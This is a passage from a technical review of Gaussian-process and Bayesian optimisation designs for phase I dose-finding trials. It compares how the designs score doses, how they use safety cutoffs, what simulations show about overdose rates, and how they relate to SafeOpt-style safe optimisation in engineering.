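Once the model takes over, Takahashi and Suzuki use four rules to decide which doses the next cohort may get. For a target of 30 per cent, they are:

- If the excess probability of the lowest dose is above 0.5, only the lowest dose is admissible.
- Every admissible dose must have an excess probability below 0.9.
- The next dose can be at most one level above the current one.
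- If two or more patients have DLTs at the current dose, the next dose must be at least one level lower, or the lowest dose if the trial is already there.

A cutoff of 0.9 removes a dose only when it is almost certainly too toxic. Under the flat prior of the single-dose calculation, three DLTs in six patients give an excess probability of 0.87 at a target of 30 per cent, so the dose still passes. The last two rules provide much of the protection that the cutoff does not. Takahashi and Suzuki chose the cutoff by balancing correct recommendations against overdoses in simulations. For a target of 10 per cent, they lowered both probability cutoffs to 0.4 because overdoses happened more easily at that target.

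Among the admissible doses, the next cohort gets the one with the largest expected improvement. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation looks for the highest or lowest point of a function, but a phase I trial looks for the dose whose toxicity is closest to θ. Takahashi and Suzuki therefore define the distance g(d) = |π(d) − θ| and look for its minimum. If g⁺ is the smallest average distance at any dose so far, the score is

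EI(d) = E[max(0, g⁺ − g(d)) | data].

For each sampled curve, the computer records how much closer dose d lies to the target than g⁺, or zero if it is no closer. The dose's score is the average of these values over all the curves. As in other uses of expected improvement, uncertainty can raise a dose's score.

In an example with a target of 30 per cent, the start-up phase gave five cohorts of three patients doses 1, 1, 2, 3 and 4, with one DLT in the first cohort and one in the fifth. Dose 4 had the highest expected improvement, so the sixth cohort also received it. None of those patients had a DLT, and the seventh cohort received dose 5. One of its three patients had a DLT, and the next dose selected using the score was again dose 5.

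At the end of the trial, the team considers only the doses whose average estimated DLT rate is below 40 per cent, and recommends the one whose rate is most likely to be between 25 and 35 per cent. The team does not use the excess probability to make this choice.

Expected improvement has a weakness as a score for choosing patients' doses, because it counts distance above and below the target equally. If the target DLT rate is 30 per cent, a dose with a 40 per cent rate is as attractive as one with a 20 per cent rate. Only the admissible set distinguishes an overdose from an underdose.

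### Searching for the boundary

Seno and colleagues put a preference for lower doses into the score itself. They treat the MTD as a boundary, with acceptable doses below it and unacceptable doses above, and the aim of the trial is to sort every dose onto the correct side. Statisticians call this problem level set estimation. Let p be the probability that a dose is acceptable, which is one minus its excess probability. The team would classify the dose as acceptable if p is at least 0.5, so the chance of being wrong is min(p, 1 − p). The score is

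p^r × min(p, 1 − p),

where r is a number the team fixes before the trial. At r = 0, this is the simple score used earlier for the five-dose example, and a dose with p = 0.6 ties with one at p = 0.4. At r = 1, the first scores 0.24 and the second 0.16, so the safer dose wins.

The table applies both designs to the five-dose example. The expected improvements come from a rough calculation.

| Dose | Excess probability | Expected improvement (percentage points) | Level-set score, r = 0 | Level-set score, r = 1 |
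|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 8% | 1.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 34% | 3.2 | 0.34 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 70% | 2.6 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 90% | 1.2 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

All three scores pick dose 3. (With only one DLT, a real trial would still be in its first stage, and both counting rules would also repeat dose 3.) Dose 4 is a close second under expected improvement and the level-set score at r = 0, but far behind at r = 1. EWOC with α at 0.25 would give the next patient dose 2.

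The weight favours safer doses only mildly, though. When p is above 0.5, the score is p^r(1 − p), which peaks at p = r/(r + 1). When p is below 0.5, the score always rises with p. At r = 1 the peak is therefore at p = 0.5, where it would be without the weight. If one dose had a 50 per cent chance of being too toxic and another had a 25 per cent chance, the design would choose the first. The peak would move to an excess probability of 0.25 (p = 0.75), the usual EWOC bound, only at r = 3. Seno and colleagues tried values up to 1.25 and recommend r = 1 for targets of 20 to 30 per cent.

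They use this score with the first three of Takahashi and Suzuki's four rules and keep the same cutoffs of 0.5 and 0.9. They drop the fourth rule, which requires a lower dose after two DLTs, because they see it as a leftover from rule-based designs such as 3+3 and think it may make the choice of dose inefficient. They also add a rule that ends the trial if the excess probability of the lowest dose reaches 0.9.

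Their published example has five doses, a target of 30 per cent and 36 patients in cohorts of three. The first stage ended after four cohorts, when two patients had had DLTs. Doses 1 to 4 were then admissible, and dose 3 had the best score. By the end of the seventh cohort, the estimated curve had moved down, every dose was admissible, and dose 4 had the best score. The trial stayed at dose 4 until the end, when the values of p were:

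| Dose | Probability acceptable, p | Excess probability | Score at r = 1 | At a cutoff of 0.9 | At EWOC's 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.000 | allowed | allowed |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.000 | allowed | allowed |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.010 | allowed | allowed |
| 4 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.218 | allowed | barred |
| 5 | 0.16 | 0.84 | 0.026 | allowed | barred |

If the trial had continued, the next cohort would have had dose 4 again, whereas EWOC would have given them dose 3 on the same posterior. Dose 5 was probably too toxic, with an excess probability of 0.84, but the 0.9 cutoff allowed it too, and only its low score kept it from being chosen. Both papers describe their rules as overdose control, the phrase in EWOC's name, but their strictness is very different from EWOC's. The argument that keeps EWOC's expected share of overdosed patients at or below 25 per cent would give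 a limit of 90 per cent here. That limit offers almost no protection, so evidence that such a design is safe has to come from simulating all its rules together.

To choose the final dose, the team compares the highest dose classified as acceptable with the lowest classified as too toxic. In the example, these were doses 4 and 5. The probability that the true DLT rate lay between 25 and 35 per cent was 0.39 for dose 4 and 0.18 for dose 5, so the team recommended dose 4. They would have recommended dose 5, despite having classified it as too toxic, if it had the higher probability and its average estimated DLT rate was no more than 40 per cent.

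Seno and colleagues also prove that a level-set search ends after a finite number of observations and, with high probability, makes only small classification errors. The proof covers a search that can test any dose at any time and scores doses by their confidence intervals. Their trial design restricts testing to an admissible set, scores doses differently and enrolls 36 patients, so the theorem supports the general approach rather than their specific design.

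### Two drugs and two outcomes

All of this assumes one drug, doses in a known order, and toxicity as the only outcome. With two drugs, the order is only partly known, because nobody can say in advance whether more of one and less of the other is safer. The best combination may also lie well inside the safe region if the benefit levels off as doses rise. A team then needs one Gaussian process for benefit and another for toxicity.

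*Bayesian Optimization for Personalized Dose-Finding Trials with Combination Therapies* (Willard, Golchi and colleagues, 2023) describes a trial design for an eye implant that releases two well-tolerated drugs. It makes the problem easier by assuming minimal toxicity, and lets the search try any dose combination. *Bayesian Optimization for Identification of Optimal Biological Dose Combinations* (Willard, Golchi and Moodie, 2024) adds a toxicity limit.

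The example is a pair of drugs, aroxybutynin and atomoxetine, for obstructive sleep apnoea, in which breathing repeatedly stops or weakens during sleep. Each drug has five levels, giving 25 combinations. Benefit is the fall in breathing interruptions per hour. Toxicity is a burden score that adds up a patient's side effects, weighted by type and severity, on a logarithmic scale. The limit therefore applies to the average burden at a combination, not to the probability of a DLT. It is about 7 for patients with severe apnoea, who may accept a higher burden, and about 4 for those with milder disease. The toxicity model also allows the burden to fall as a dose increases, because an earlier trial had suggested that adding a little aroxybutynin to atomoxetine reduced side effects.

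The acquisition function is constrained expected improvement. Suppose the best acceptable combination so far has an average benefit of b, and that the GP gives combination d an average benefit of μ with standard deviation s. With z = (μ − b)/s, the score is

[(μ − b)Φ(z) + sφ(z)] × Pr(toxicity at d is within the limit | data),

where φ and Φ are the normal density and its cumulative distribution. The bracket is ordinary expected improvement. Willard and colleagues average the whole expression over many posterior samples, because b and the settings of both GPs are themselves uncertain.

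Two hypothetical combinations show how the score trades expected improvement against the risk of toxicity. Combination A has the same average benefit as the best so far, with a standard deviation of 2, and a 90 per cent chance of being within the limit. Its expected improvement is 0.80 and its score is 0.72. Combination B looks one unit worse on average, but with a standard deviation of 4 it might be much better, and its expected improvement is 1.15. If B has an even chance of being too toxic, it scores 0.57 and A is chosen. B is chosen instead once that chance drops below about 0.37.

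The safety probability here is a weight that lowers the score of a risky combination but never rules it out. The next patients will get a combination with a 30 per cent chance of being acceptable over one with a 90 per cent chance if its expected improvement is more than three times as large. Like EWOC's cutoff, the weight does not account for the size of a possible overdose.

The design's other protection is a region of permitted combinations that grows on a fixed schedule. Within each severity group, the first two patients get the lowest level of both drugs. At the growth rate used in the simulations, the next two can get any of nine combinations, up to the middle level of each drug. The two after that can get any of the 25, including the highest level of both drugs. The region grows this way whatever happened to the first four patients. This may be reasonable for drugs like the sleep apnoea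 ones, which Willard and colleagues expected to have no serious side effects, but it would be hard to defend for a toxic cancer drug.

A trial can stop early when the team is fairly sure which combination is best. Each posterior sample of the benefit and toxicity surfaces has its own best acceptable combination, so a large set of samples gives the probability that each of the 25 combinations is best. The design measures the spread of these probabilities by their entropy, −Σ p log p. If all 25 were equally likely, the entropy would be 3.2. The thresholds in the sleep apnoea simulations ran from 1.25 to 1.45, which is about the entropy of four equally likely combinations. The entropy has to stay below the threshold for three steps in a row, so that a chance result in one cohort can't end the trial. The team then recommends the combination with the highest probability of being best.

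### Looking one cohort ahead

Expected improvement measures how good a combination might turn out to be, but it does not account for how the next cohort's results would change the final recommendation. *Bayesian Optimization for Dose Finding with Two Agents* (Wang and Love, 2026) uses the constrained knowledge gradient, a score that accounts for this effect.

They start from a hard cutoff. A combination passes if the probability that its average toxicity is within the limit is above τ. Their reference value for τ is 0.7, which is the same as requiring an excess probability below 0.3, and they also test values from 0.5 to 0.9. If the trial ended now, the team would recommend the passing combination with the highest estimated benefit. Call that benefit V. For each candidate, the computer then does the following:

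1. Consider the results that the next two patients might have at that combination, for both benefit and toxicity.
2. Update both GPs for each possible result.
3. Apply the cutoff again, since some combinations may now pass that failed before, and others may now fail.
4. Find the highest estimated benefit among the combinations that pass.
5. Average this over all the possible results and subtract V.

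Wang and Love derived a way to calculate the average directly instead of by simulation. Their method takes about a tenth of a second for 25 combinations.

The score can be negative, which is strange for something meant to measure the value of information. Suppose combination A is certainly safe and has a benefit of 5. Combination B is untested, with an estimated benefit of 7 and an excess probability of 0.28. The cutoff is 0.3, so B is allowed and V is 7. If a cohort tries B, perhaps half of the possible toxicity results would push its excess probability over 0.3, which would rule B out and lower V to 5. The other half would leave V at 7. The average is 6, so testing B scores −1. This ignores anything the cohort would reveal about benefit, which can only add to the score. Testing A changes nothing and scores 0.

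The next cohort would then get A, and if the trial ended there, the team would recommend B, which nobody has taken. This can happen because Wang and Love require no minimum number of patients at the recommended combination. They attribute negative scores to the part of the calculation where toxicity results rule out promising combinations, and note that such a score does not mean information would harm someone free to choose in another way. Still, the example suggests a bad incentive, because the score is higher for tests that might bring a promising combination inside the limit and lower for tests that might show that one is too toxic. This may partly explain why the rule recommended combinations above the limit more often than constrained expected improvement did in their simulations.

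The calculation also extends only one cohort ahead, so it leaves out what later cohorts could add and whether the trial might stop before reaching them. Seno and colleagues briefly tried a look-ahead score for one drug but set it aside because it tended to pick untested doses, which led to more overdosing.

### Hard cutoffs and soft weights

A hard cutoff can allow a dose with a 0.29 probability of being too high and reject one with a probability of 0.31, while treating 0.01 and 0.29 the same. Posteriors based on a few dozen patients are not precise enough to justify such a sharp distinction. But a safety committee can check the rule at every step, and if the model is right, the cutoff limits the expected share of patients who get too high a dose. A soft weight changes smoothly and distinguishes 0.01 from 0.29, but it doesn't provide that limit. The risk it allows depends on the model's estimate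 of the available benefit, which is mostly a guess early in a trial.

Most designs combine a soft safety weight with a cutoff. The level-set design uses the weight p^r inside a loose cutoff of 0.9. When Wang and Love ran constrained expected improvement for comparison, they applied it only to combinations that had passed their cutoff, so the safety probability counted twice. A cautious team could use any of these scores inside EWOC's stricter bound of 0.25. Few doses would then remain, so the choice among them would matter less. In the five-dose example, only doses 1 and 2 would be left, and dose 2 would rank first on every score in the table.

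### When no dose passes

A strict cutoff can also leave the admissible set empty. The drug may be too toxic at every dose, or a few early DLTs may have made it look that way. The protocol then needs a fallback rule, and these rules differ a good deal between designs.

| Design | What the next cohort gets | What the trial recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Takahashi and Suzuki | The lowest dose, once its excess probability is above 0.5 | A dose, even if all are above the limit |
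| Seno and colleagues | The lowest dose, until its excess probability reaches 0.9 and the trial stops | The lowest dose, if the trial runs to the end |
| Willard and colleagues | The combination with the highest score, unless an optional rule stops the trial | The combination most likely to be best |
| Wang and Love, all combinations open from the start | The combination most likely to be acceptable | The combination most likely to be acceptable |
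| Wang and Love, combinations opened gradually | The same, but the third failure in a row stops the trial | Nothing, if the trial has stopped |

The first two designs can keep treating patients at a dose that is more likely than not too toxic. In one of Takahashi and Suzuki's scenarios, the lowest dose causes DLTs in 40 per cent of patients and the target is 30 per cent. Every simulated trial still ended with a recommended dose, and Takahashi and Suzuki count the lowest dose as the correct choice because it is closest to the target. A doctor who wanted to know whether the drug was tolerable at all would consider that recommendation a failure.

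A purely soft weight never rules out every combination, since some combination always has the highest score. Willard and colleagues offer a separate rule that stops the trial if, for three steps in a row, no combination reaches a chosen probability of being acceptable. They switched it off in their simulations because they assumed at least one combination would be safe.

Wang and Love describe their fallback as a way to keep a simulation running and say that a clinical trial would need separate safety rules. The fallback can affect many trials, even though every scenario they simulated contains an acceptable combination. In one scenario, between 17 and 42 per cent of the knowledge-gradient trials, depending on the cutoff, ended by recommending a combination that had failed the test.

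Designs outside the GP family vary just as much in how readily they reject a drug. *Optimal Biological Dose Combination Finding* (2026) compared three designs for drug combinations in a scenario where every combination was too toxic, so the correct result was to recommend none. A design that uses the raw proportions of patients with each outcome did this in 94.5 per cent of trials. A design that fits a parametric model did so in 39.1 per cent, and Comb-BOIN12, which extends the BOIN approach to combinations, in 18.4 per cent. But the first design also often recommended nothing when an acceptable combination existed.

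## Testing the whole design by simulation

The many parts of a dose-finding design interact in ways that are hard to work out on paper, so statisticians simulate the whole protocol before any patient enrols.

Statisticians first invent a drug by choosing its true DLT rate at each dose. Seno and colleagues, for example, used one with rates of 1, 12, 30, 41 and 55 per cent at its five doses, so with a target of 30 per cent the MTD is dose 3. The computer simulates giving dose 1 to three patients, each with a 1 per cent chance of a DLT, and draws their outcomes at random. It then applies the design's rules to those outcomes, without using the true rates, to find the next dose, and repeats these steps until the trial ends. The statisticians run the trial thousands of times, then do the same for other invented drugs.

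The resulting averages are called the design's operating characteristics. Correct selection is the share of trials that recommend the true MTD. Overdose selection is the share that recommend a dose above it, and overdose allocation is the share of patients who get such a dose during the trial. A patient on dose 4 of this drug counts as overdosed even without a DLT, because the dose's true DLT rate is 41 per cent. Nobody could count overdoses this way in a real trial, because the true rates are unknown. *BOIN Designs for Dose Escalation With Selected Dose Combinations* (2026) uses overdose selection to judge the safety of the recommendation, and allocation and DLT counts to judge that of the patients in the trial.

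Even good designs often miss the MTD. *A dose-finding design for phase I clinical trials* (Xu, Zhang and Mu, 2022) reports that existing designs find it in 30 to 80 per cent of trials with 30 patients, depending on the conditions. Estimating this rate by simulation also introduces random error. If a design finds the MTD half the time, the standard error of the estimate is about one percentage point with 2,000 runs and five with 100.

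### Twenty invented drugs

Seno and colleagues tested the designs on 20 hypothetical drugs, ten with a target DLT rate of 20 per cent and ten with a target of 30 per cent. They simulated 2,000 trials of up to 36 patients for each combination of drug and design. They took the toxicity curves from an earlier paper on a different design, so the curves are less likely to favour the new one. The table averages the published results. Its overdose columns leave out the four drugs whose MTD is the highest dose, because no patient can receive a higher one.

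| Design | Correct selection | Overdose selection | Overdose allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level-set, r = 1 | 62% | 27% | 22% |
| Level-set, r = 0 | 58% | 31% | 28% |
| Expected improvement | 60% | 29% | 24% |
| CRM | 57% | 34% | 32% |
| BOIN | 52% | 26% | 24% |

The expected-improvement row is for Takahashi and Suzuki's design, without its fourth safety rule and with the level-set design's priors. It therefore differs from the level-set rows mainly in the score and the final choice.

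Raising r from 0 to 1 spared about two and a half patients per trial from an overdose and made the recommendations slightly more accurate. The downside was for drugs with a high MTD. For one drug whose MTD was the highest dose, the share of patients who received that dose fell from 48 to 42 per cent, though the trials selected the correct dose about as often.

The CRM selected the correct dose most often for four drugs, all with an MTD at dose 4 or 5. Its largest lead over the level-set design with r = 1 was 75 to 68 per cent. It did worst on a drug whose DLT rate jumps from 7 to 30 per cent between doses 2 and 3 and then rises slowly to 35 and 42 per cent, a shape that its one-parameter curve can't fit. There it found the MTD in 44 per cent of trials, compared with 65 per cent for the level-set design, and gave 42 per cent of patients too high a dose, compared with 23 per cent. Most of those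 overdoses were mild, however, and the number of patients with DLTs differed by only about one per trial.

This CRM used the closest-to-target rule and did not allow doses to be skipped. The more cautious CRM in Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' comparison would probably have overdosed fewer patients. Seno and colleagues also did not test EWOC, the original overdose rule, so their results can't show whether a GP design is safer than EWOC.

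BOIN selected overdoses least often on most drugs, partly because more of its trials stopped without recommending a dose. On a drug whose lowest dose was the MTD, 34 per cent of BOIN trials made no recommendation, compared with 23 per cent of level-set trials. Both designs selected an overdose in about 32 per cent of all trials. But among the trials that recommended a dose, the dose was too high in 49 per cent of BOIN trials and 41 per cent of level-set trials. All 20 drugs had an acceptable dose, so stopping without a recommendation was always a mistake, and the simulations don't show how reliably either design would reject a drug that is too toxic at every dose.

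### Overdoses during the trial and after it

Wang and Love found that a design can protect the patients in the trial and still recommend unsafe doses. They compared four scores for choosing the next combination of the simulated sleep apnoea drugs, where the limit applies to the average burden of side effects. Two were their one-cohort lookahead and constrained expected improvement. The other two are based only on toxicity. Targeted mean squared error favours combinations whose toxicity is uncertain and close to the limit. The entropy rule favours the combination whose results should best help sort all the combinations into acceptable and too toxic.

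Everything else was the same for all four, including the posterior test and the rule for the final choice. Each trial began with four observations, and the design then assigned 36 participants. The table averages results over two severity groups and five cutoffs, with 200 runs of each.

| Score | Overdose allocation | Overdose selection | Benefit of the recommendation (fewer breathing interruptions per hour) |
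|---|---|---|---|
| Lookahead | 17.9% | 18.8% | 7.5 |
| Targeted mean squared error | 27.1% | 11.9% | 7.4 |
| Entropy | 22.4% | 18.7% | 8.0 |
| Constrained expected improvement | 15.1% | 10.5% | 6.7 |

The lookahead rule overdosed about three fewer participants per trial than targeted mean squared error did, but its final recommendation was too toxic more often, in 18.8 per cent of trials compared with 11.9 per cent. Wang and Love found the same pattern on three other invented response surfaces.

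One likely reason is that testing near the limit puts participants at risk but also shows where the limit is. This can't be the full explanation, because the entropy rule also concentrates on toxicity, and its recommendations were too toxic about as often as the lookahead rule's. The entropy rule's recommendations were also the most beneficial. Wang and Love suggest that when toxicity is less uncertain, more of the effective combinations can pass the test.

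It isn't obvious which kind of overdose is worse. Trial participants are few, and doctors watch them closely. A recommended dose usually goes to a larger group, but the next trial can still lower it. A team could make either rule look safer by reporting only one of the two figures.

### What a strict cutoff costs

Wang and Love also tested five cutoffs. These run from 0.5 down to 0.1 when expressed as the highest excess probability allowed, and EWOC's usual 0.25 falls between two of them. The table shows how often each score led to the best acceptable combination out of 25.

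| Highest excess probability allowed | Lookahead | Targeted mean squared error | Entropy | Constrained expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 21% | 25% | 22% | 17% |
| 0.4 | 18% | 20% | 21% | 10% |
| 0.3 | 14% | 14% | 15% | 7% |
| 0.2 | 10% | 11% | 11% | 7% |
| 0.1 | 6% | 6% | 10% | 6% |

A rough calculation shows why accuracy falls so far. For severe apnoea, the best combination's average toxicity score is 0.38 below the limit, while scores vary between patients with a standard deviation of 1.29. If the only evidence came from patients on that combination, and their average score equalled the true one, it would take about 19 patients to bring the combination's excess probability below 0.1, but only three or four to bring it below 0.3. For milder apnoea the margin is 0.22, and meeting the stricter cutoff would take about 57 patients, more than the whole trial. The GP also uses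 evidence from nearby combinations, which helps, but a good combination close to the limit will often fail a strict test because the trial is small.

The loss of benefit from lowering the cutoff is clearest in a second set of simulations, which opened the combinations gradually. When the cutoff went from 0.3 to 0.1, the share of trials in which the lookahead rule selected an overdose fell from 18.5 to 4.5 per cent. Its recommendations then reduced interruptions by an average of 5.4 per hour instead of 7.3, a quarter less, and the share of trials that stopped without a recommendation rose from 3 to 17 per cent. With the other three scores, the benefit fell by 19 to 26 per cent.

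A strict cutoff also makes the choice of score matter less. With all combinations open and a cutoff of 0.5, the lookahead rule recommended combinations with 1.2 fewer interruptions per hour than those recommended by constrained expected improvement, but its recommendations were too toxic more often, by 13 percentage points. At a cutoff of 0.1, the differences shrank to 0.2 interruptions per hour and about 3 percentage points.

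### Recommendations that pass the test and are still too toxic

On another surface, loosely inspired by a real trial of the two apnoea drugs, every recommendation passed the posterior test under both the lookahead rule and constrained expected improvement, but 20.4 per cent of the lookahead rule's recommendations were actually above the limit, compared with 0.2 per cent for constrained expected improvement. Both used the same model, test and method for making the final choice, so the difference came from which combinations the participants had taken.

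An unsafe combination can still pass the test. Averaged over the five cutoffs, the test allows an excess probability of up to 0.3, so an error rate of 20.4 per cent is within the allowed range. The final choice probably adds to the errors, because both benefit and side effects rise with dose on this surface. A combination slightly above the limit can pass because its few participants happened to tolerate it well. It will then often have the highest estimated benefit of those that passed, so the trial will recommend it.

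The 0.2 per cent also came with lower benefit. The best acceptable combination lay exactly on the limit, with a benefit of about 45 on the surface's scale. Constrained expected improvement's recommendations averaged 3 to 6 points less benefit than the lookahead rule's. A team that knew only that the recommendation had passed the test could not tell which of these two situations it was in.

### Getting the noise wrong

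In these simulations, Wang and Love gave the model the true amount of variation between patients on the same combination, which a real team would have to estimate. A yes-or-no DLT avoids this problem because its rate determines its variance. If the team assumes half the true standard deviation, the posterior is too narrow. In a simple calculation with a flat prior, a combination whose excess probability appears to be 0.10 actually has one of 0.26. If the team assumes double the true value, an apparent 0.10 is actually about 0.005, and the design rejects combinations that are almost certainly acceptable.

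Wang and Love measured both errors with 500 runs, analysing each trial after 20, 40 and 80 responses. The trade-off persisted in all nine settings. Compared with targeted mean squared error, the lookahead rule allocated overdoses less often, by 3 to 9 percentage points, but selected them more often, by 2 to 9 points. The selection difference was uncertain in one setting.

The lookahead rule's ranking against the entropy rule was less stable. After 40 responses, with the noise understated, the lookahead rule had less overdose allocation but more overdose selection than the entropy rule. With the noise overstated, both differences reversed. A team that misjudged the noise could therefore use simulations to choose between these two rules and get the opposite of what it wanted. For overdoses, Wang and Love report only the differences between rules, so their results don't show how many extra overdoses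 a wrong noise level would cause.

### When patients differ

Willard and colleagues simulated a sleep apnoea trial 1,000 times, with up to 120 participants split between severe and milder disease. Without early stopping, the trials found the best of the 25 combinations 77 per cent of the time for severe apnoea, 48 per cent for milder apnoea, and 40 per cent for both together. They selected an overdose at most 20 per cent of the time. Results were better for severe apnoea because the drugs' effect there was larger relative to the variation between patients. Early stopping reduced the number of participants, but it made correct selection less common and overdose selection more common.

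These figures are far better than Wang and Love's, although both teams used the same simulated drugs. With constrained expected improvement and a cutoff of 0.3, Wang and Love's trials found the best combination only 7 per cent of the time. Unlike Willard and colleagues, Wang and Love had 40 responses per group, analysed the groups separately, applied a hard cutoff and started from a flat guess about benefit and toxicity. Willard and colleagues set their priors using the same response surfaces that generated the simulated patients, and in a separate set of scenarios their results were sensitive to the first guess at the curves. Their 77 and 48 per cent are therefore probably optimistic for a real trial, where nobody knows the true surfaces.

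Those separate scenarios varied how much two groups of patients differed. When toxicity was the same or slightly different, the trials found the best combination for both groups about 20 to 34 per cent of the time. When it differed greatly, this fell to about 10 per cent, and the share of trials that recommended an overdose for the more sensitive group rose above the 20 to 30 per cent that Willard and colleagues describe as typically acceptable. Differences in benefit mattered less, because they didn't change which combination was best. All the performance measures concern the final recommendation, so they don't show how many participants received too high a dose during the trial.

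Ignoring the groups can be worse. In earlier simulations with 80 participants and minimal toxicity, Willard and colleagues found that tailoring the dose to each group was highly beneficial when groups responded differently, even though each group then supplied half as many participants per combination.

*Safe Exploration in Dose Finding Clinical Trials with Heterogeneous Participants* (Chien, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2024) tested SAFE-T, a design that links different groups' toxicity curves through Gaussian processes and allows only doses that are below the toxicity limit with high confidence. Each of the 18 scenarios had 100 simulated trials, with 51 participants from two groups in each trial. In 16 scenarios, SAFE-T gave the fewest unsafe doses, or about as few as the best of its competitors, which were 3+3, the CRM and a machine-learning method for mixed populations. In a scenario where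 no dose was safe, SAFE-T's early stopping rule spared the remaining participants from unsafe doses.

In another scenario, one group was more sensitive to the drug. The 3+3 design and the CRM, which ignored the groups, gave far more unsafe doses to the sensitive group than to the other. SAFE-T kept the rate of unsafe doses low in both groups, whichever was larger. The simulated trials had 201 participants, though most early-phase trials have fewer than 100.

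Chien and colleagues also prove that, if the true curves come from the model's prior, every dose after the start-up phase is approximately safe with high probability. The curves they invented for their simulations did not come from that prior. When they extended SAFE-T to a continuous range of doses, 21 per cent of participants in one group and 26 per cent in the other got an unsafe dose in one of the four scenarios.

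### No GP dose-finding trial found in patients

No published drug trial appears to have used a Gaussian process to choose patients' doses, although a brief search could have missed one. Willard and colleagues' first design came from an industry-sponsored problem and their second from plans for a sleep apnoea trial, but they tested both only by simulation. Recent trials still use simpler curves. For example, the original design for a trial of BTZ-043, a tuberculosis drug, used a two-parameter Bayesian logistic model, according to *An evaluation of designs for Phase I/IIa dose-finding studies in Tuberculosis*.

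Researchers have also used GPs to choose stimulation settings and tasks for people during an experiment. *Efficiently searching through large tACS parameter spaces using closed-loop Bayesian optimization* used a GP to pick pairs of settings for a weak electrical current applied to the scalp, and the person's responses to each pair helped determine the next. *A Bayesian optimization approach for rapidly mapping residual network function in stroke* used one to choose which task a patient in a brain scanner would do next. These experiments show that a GP can be updated quickly enough to guide decisions about a person. They are weak evidence about overdose control, because a badly chosen scanner task mostly wastes time.

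Chien and colleagues expect the complexity of GPs to hinder their use, because the people who run trials hesitate to adopt unproven methods. Simulations can't fully resolve that concern. In Wang and Love's simulations, for example, every result arrives before the next cohort starts, nobody drops out and no safety committee intervenes, whereas one did intervene in the rViscumin trial.

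## Comparing overdose control with safe Bayesian optimisation

GPs may not have been used in real dose-finding trials yet, but engineers have used them to tune machines for years. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) reviews 110 studies that did this on physical hardware. A bad setting can crash a drone or damage a robot, so some engineers use safe Bayesian optimisation, which tries only settings that are very probably safe under the model.

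Stenger and colleagues distinguish this from constrained Bayesian optimisation, in which only the final setting has to stay within the limit and the search may break it. Constrained expected improvement, the score that Willard and colleagues used for the sleep apnoea drugs, is a constrained method. A few methods between the two allow a fixed number of violations. Overdose control is closest to these, since EWOC limits the expected number of overdoses but does not rule them out.

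### How SafeOpt chooses a setting

The most popular safe method is SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015. The engineer must supply at least one setting that is already known to be safe. Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023), in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, describe a version with one GP for benefit and another for safety. In each round, the computer does the following:

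1. Calculate an interval for the benefit and the harm of every setting, running from β standard deviations below the mean to β above it.
2. Put a setting in the safe set if the top of its harm interval is within the limit. The starting settings always stay in.
3. List the safe settings that could be the best one. A setting qualifies if the top of its benefit interval is at least as high as the bottom of every other safe setting's.
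4. List the safe settings that could enlarge the safe set. For each one, pretend that a test there gave the most favourable harm result in its interval, and check whether any new setting would then pass.
5. From these two lists, test the setting with the most uncertain benefit or harm.

In a hypothetical example, the limit on harm is 30 and setting 1 is the known safe start.

| Setting | Benefit interval | Harm interval | Safe | Could be the best |
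|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 to 14 | 2 to 8 | yes | no |
| 2 | 15 to 25 | 5 to 20 | yes | yes |
| 3 | 20 to 36 | 10 to 28 | yes | yes |
| 4 | 22 to 50 | 15 to 45 | no | |
| 5 | 20 to 60 | 15 to 70 | no | |

Setting 1 can't be the best, because its benefit is at most 14 and setting 3's is at least 20. A harm result of 10 at setting 3 might also lower the top of setting 4's harm interval to below 30. Setting 3 has the widest intervals of the candidates, so the engineer tests it next.

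EWOC would also choose setting 3, because it is the highest admissible one. But the two methods often choose different settings. SafeOpt will go back to a low setting if the results there are more uncertain, which does little harm on a machine. In a trial, the same choice could give a patient a dose too weak to help.

SafeOpt can also miss the best safe setting, because it finds only the best one it can reach from the start by safe steps. Castell Blasco and Bouton (2026) met this problem when tuning simulated mobile phone antennas. In *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization*, they copy data, ten points by default, from the antenna whose past behaviour is most similar. In one example, this gave the search access to three separate safe regions. But the safety test also uses the copied data, so misleading data could make an unsafe setting look safe. Drug trials rarely need such a remedy, because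 toxicity normally rises with dose, so the safe doses form one unbroken range starting at the lowest dose.

### Both tests on one scale

Suppose that the posterior for harm at some setting is normal, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and that the limit is L. For a DLT rate, all three would be on the log-odds scale. The excess probability is 1 − Φ((L − μ)/σ), and it is at or below a cutoff c exactly when

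μ + zσ ≤ L, where z = Φ⁻¹(1 − c).

SafeOpt's test has the same form, with the multiplier β in place of z. The table converts some common rules for a target DLT rate of 30 per cent. The fourth column assumes σ is 1, roughly the uncertainty at dose 5 in the earlier five-dose example. The last column uses the flat prior from the single-dose calculation and gives the number of DLT-free patients a dose would need to pass on its own results.

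| Rule | Highest excess probability | z | Highest median DLT rate that passes | Clean patients needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose cutoff in the GP trial designs | 0.9 | −1.28 | 61% | 0 |
| Even odds | 0.5 | 0 | 30% | 1 |
| EWOC's usual bound | 0.25 | 0.67 | 18% | 3 |
| SafeOpt with a multiplier of 2 | 0.023 | 2 | 5% | 10 |
| SafeOpt with a multiplier of 3 | 0.001 | 3 | 2% | 18 |

When z is negative, a dose can pass even though its expected toxicity is above the limit. EWOC and SafeOpt both require expected toxicity to be below the limit by a margin, and SafeOpt's margin is three times as many standard deviations as EWOC's. Few phase I trials could enrol enough patients to observe ten without toxicity at every dose, although a model that links the doses would need fewer.

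The two fields also define a violation differently. In most of the theory, a violation is a test at a setting whose true harm is above the limit, which corresponds to an overdose in a trial. Stenger and colleagues use a stricter definition, which requires every noisy measurement to be within the limit. A cancer trial could not apply that definition to DLTs, because even an acceptable dose causes some.

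### One round or the whole run

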